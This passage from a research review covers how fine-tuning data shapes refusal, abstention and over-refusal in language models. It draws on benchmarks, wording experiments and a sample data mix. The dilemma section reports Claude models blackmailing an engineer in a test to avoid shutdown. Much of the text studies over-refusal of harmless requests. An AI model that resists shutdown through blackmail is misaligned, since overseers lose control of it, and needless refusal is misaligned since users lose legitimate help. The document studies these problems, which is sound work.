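However, these deletions surely left more refusals in the other 97.5% of the data. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee removed larger shares in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, from a checkpoint before its chat training, on about 25,000 examples, after removing the 10% or 25% most closely linked to one of seven behaviours.

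For six of the behaviours, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid, targeted removal did little more than random removal. The exception was refusal, which fell when the researchers removed the examples linked to it. Training on coding problems alone didn't increase refusal at all, but refusal came back when they added the linked examples to those problems.

Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already exposed the model to assistants with many of the other behaviours, so any chat data would bring those behaviours out, while refusal had to be taught. But fine-tuning also seemed to teach the model to tell users that their feelings are valid, and filtering didn't reliably remove that behaviour. Leaving out examples of a behaviour probably matters most when they were its main source and nearly all of them are left out.

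Rewriting the training replies isn't guaranteed to work either. In one experiment, removing bold type from every training reply did not change how often the model used it.

### Should a refusal give its reasons?

Since contradictory replies have such strong effects, the wording of a counterexample may matter too. Kim and Kim varied the wording of the same 256 safety replies and kept the requests fixed. The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled on two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (XSTest and OKTest) and two standard sets of harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

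| Content of the safety replies | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| One of 15 refusals, then reasons | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that don't name the request | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

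When a model replies with only reasons, it declines without saying so. For example, it might explain that counterfeiting money is illegal and describe the penalties, but not give the help the user asked for.

The polite opening, "Thank you for asking!", has nothing to do with refusing, yet it made the model turn down almost as many harmless requests as a stock refusal did. A fixed opening like this can follow any request, while "Counterfeiting money is illegal" fits only requests about counterfeiting. A model can therefore learn to produce the fixed opening in response to a single suspicious word, and the rest of the reply then follows from it.

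To test the link with single words, Kim and Kim put the stock refusal only in the roughly 51 replies to requests that contained a given word. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%, and its replies to requests with the other words hardly changed, except for "money". When the word was "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% whenever the refusals were paired with any other word, so most of the drop had nothing to do with the word "money".

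Leaving out the refusal sentence made the models slightly less safe. Harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% in Llama and from 0% to 6% in Mistral-7B. The two kinds of training performed about equally on four tests that disguise harmful requests. A developer could keep an explicit refusal for clarity and still benefit from varying its wording, placing it at the end, or both. With the stock refusal at the end, Llama fulfilled 60% of the XSTest requests.

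### Pairs that differ in one respect

A model trained on hundreds of well-explained refusals can still learn the wrong cue. If every training request about locks ends in a refusal, the word "locks" predicts refusal perfectly. If the data also includes an equal number of harmless requests about locks with helpful answers, the word no longer predicts refusal, and the model has to use whatever else separates the two groups.

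Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) describes CoCoNot, a dataset built partly on this idea. It contains requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfil, along with a contrast set of harmless look-alikes, such as a question about how to break into the car detailing business. In tests on Tülu 2 7B, continued supervised training with LoRA gave the best balance between declining and general ability. Preference training on the contrast set then reduced over-refusal further.

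The near-miss tool examples from Kovalenko and Redchych work in a similar way.

Supervised fine-tuning on fixed replies needs answerable cases in its data, even though *AbstentionOPSD* reports that training on unanswerable problems alone beat training on the mixed set. In that paper, a frozen copy of the model already answered the solvable problems well and corrected the model at every token, a correction that supervised fine-tuning lacks.

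### Covering more kinds of occasion

CoCoNot also covers many situations besides harmful requests. A user may rely on a false premise, leave out a necessary detail, or ask about events after the model's training ended. A user may also ask for something the model can't do, such as drawing, or treat the model as a person. Depending on the situation, the right reply may be a refusal, a correction, or a question.

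The existing models that Ai2 tested were best at declining unsafe requests and questions with no single right answer. On incomplete requests and requests beyond their abilities, even GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 70B complied up to 30% of the time. Safety training had evidently not taught these models to recognize false premises, such as a question that assumes George Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*. A system prompt describing when not to comply helped mainly with unsafe requests and those that treated the model as a person, and had mixed effects on the rest.

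The rewriting experiments also suggest that each reason for abstaining needs its own examples. Luo's team had selected examples using mostly questions with unknown answers or false premises, and abstention rose most on those two kinds of question. On questions with missing context, the selected examples often raised abstention less than randomly chosen ones.

The setting can matter as much as the kind of request. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether models abstain when the documents supplied with a question are flawed. When there were several documents, even leading models chose correctly less than half the time, and they were sometimes overconfident and sometimes too cautious.

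Real requests can also combine parts that should be answered with parts that shouldn't. *Knowing What Not to Answer* tests vision-language models on such requests and reports that targeted fine-tuning improves the models' performance. A training set in which every reply either fully answers or fully declines contains no examples of answering one part of a request and declining another.

### Advice about dilemmas

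Nobody can write a counterexample for every situation, so the best ones would change behaviour in situations they don't resemble. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training data that would do this after Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model acting as an agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and the right response was to decline.

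Nearly all of those models' harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools. The researchers think this gap was largely responsible for the misbehaviour in the dilemmas, because a model with no training for a situation falls back on what pretraining taught it about how AIs behave in stories. When they added tool definitions to the existing chat-based training, the misbehaviour fell substantially, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

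They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it took the unethical action, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

| Additional training | Size | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
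| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewrite | | 19% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the right action in nearly the same situation had only a modest effect, but examples that also showed why the action was right had a much larger one. Examples of the AI advising a user who faced a dilemma worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the AI did not face the dilemma itself. They also did better on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour.

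The quality of the reasoning accounts for most of the gain, and the subject may explain why the gain carried over to the broader audit. For the successful version, Claude had rewritten each reply to fit the constitution that Anthropic wrote for it. Without that step, the advice did slightly worse than the plain examples of the right action (last row), so these results don't show that advice is a better subject than agent dilemmas.

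Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the risk of training on cases like the test. Its training included artificial dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those examples, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved.

Success of this kind may not be typical. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was describing work at the same company, months after the advice experiments. Reasons and principles seem to improve the odds that a counterexample carries over, but a developer can't assume that it has.

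### Measuring over-refusal

Every method so far risks making a model decline too much, so each needs a test on requests the model should fulfil. XSTest, OKTest and OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) serve this purpose. Their scores mean little without a matching test on harmful requests, because a model that never refuses gets a perfect score. In September 2026, Kim and Kim published both kinds of result for four released chat models.

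| Model | Harmless look-alikes fulfilled, XSTest | Harmless look-alikes fulfilled, OKTest | Harmful requests fulfilled, AdvBench | Harmful requests fulfilled, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 82% | 7% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 76% | 72% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93% | 88% | 13% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 96% | 84% | 69% | 78% |

Mistral's model looks best on XSTest only because it rarely refuses anything. Llama's model gives a better idea of what careful training can do. The base version of that model came fairly close, with 80% and 72% on the look-alikes, after training on only 1,280 examples, 256 of which were safety examples with specific reasons.

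Some versions of these tests combine the two kinds of request in one score, which makes the result hard to interpret. Luo's team reports that OLMo2-7B's XSTest score dropped from 0.52 to 0.25 after examples were rewritten to strengthen refusal, and attributes the drop to over-refusal. But rewriting the same examples as promises to comply also gave 0.25, so the score can't be measuring over-refusal alone.

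Ordinary users also meet the problem less often than these tests suggest. If 1% of a product's requests are look-alikes and the model turns down 15% of those, it wrongly declines about one request in 670. That may be acceptable for a recipe assistant but not for a service used by locksmiths or pharmacists, whose harmless requests often contain suspicious words.

Over-refusal also has causes other than look-alike wording. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models refuse to help users get around rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. In such cases the model may understand the request but misjudge whether the rule deserves to be followed. Testing the model with harmless requests about killing weeds can't reveal that error.

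### A worked data mix

Suppose a hardware shop wants to fine-tune a chat model on 10,000 examples of helping customers. One starting point, based on the evidence above, is a mix of 8,400 ordinary examples and 800 pairs, though nobody has tested this exact combination. Each pair contains a request the assistant should decline and a similar one it should fulfil.

| Occasion to decline | Matched request to fulfil | Pairs |
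|---|---|---|
| A customer wants to get past a neighbour's lock | A customer has lost the key to their own shed | 250 |
| A customer asks which battery fits a hand saw | A customer asks which battery fits a cordless saw | 100 |
| A customer asks how much paint a room needs but not how big it is | A customer gives the room's measurements | 100 |
| A customer asks what timber will cost next year | A customer asks for today's price, which is in the prompt | 100 |
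| A customer asks where a parcel is, and the only function checks stock | The same question, with a tracking function available | 150 |
| A customer mentions cancelling an order but hasn't confirmed it | A customer has confirmed which order to cancel | 100 |

The table describes one example of each type, but the 100 to 250 pairs should vary in subject, length and phrasing. Some should be questions and others instructions, because Bianchi's team found that models trained to refuse harmful questions followed more harmful instructions than models trained to refuse harmful instructions. A few should include both a part to answer and a part to decline.

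Replies that decline make up 8% of all examples, and refusals of harmful requests make up 2.5%, close to the smallest share that made LLaMA substantially less harmful. Each declining reply gives a reason specific to the request, avoids a fixed opening, and offers what help it can, such as asking for the room's measurements.

These proportions are for supervised fine-tuning. If the shop used reinforcement fine-tuning on the pairs alone, half of the problems would be unanswerable, which could reward a model for always abstaining. The shop would also need to penalize needless abstention, as Liang and colleagues did.

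The shop's own requests can't show whether the model has learned to decline or has only learned about paint and parcels. The tests should therefore come from elsewhere:

- harmful requests on other subjects and the harmless half of XSTest, both in plain chat and with tools available
- unanswerable and answerable questions about history and medicine, in equal numbers
- a travel-booking system with unfamiliar functions, some of them unsuitable and some irreversible
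- ordinary tasks that the original model did well

For comparison, the shop should train one version that replaces all the pairs with ordinary examples, and another that keeps the 800 declining examples but replaces their matches with ordinary examples. Six more versions would each leave out one row of the table. Training each version with three random seeds would help separate real differences from chance.

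If the model refuses harmful requests in the shop but not elsewhere, the pairs need to cover a wider range of subjects before the shop adds more of them. If it refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the training data needs more matched requests. If a version trained without the parcel examples still declines to use unsuitable travel functions, the model is already learning that behaviour from the other rows, and the shop can replace those 150 pairs with other examples.
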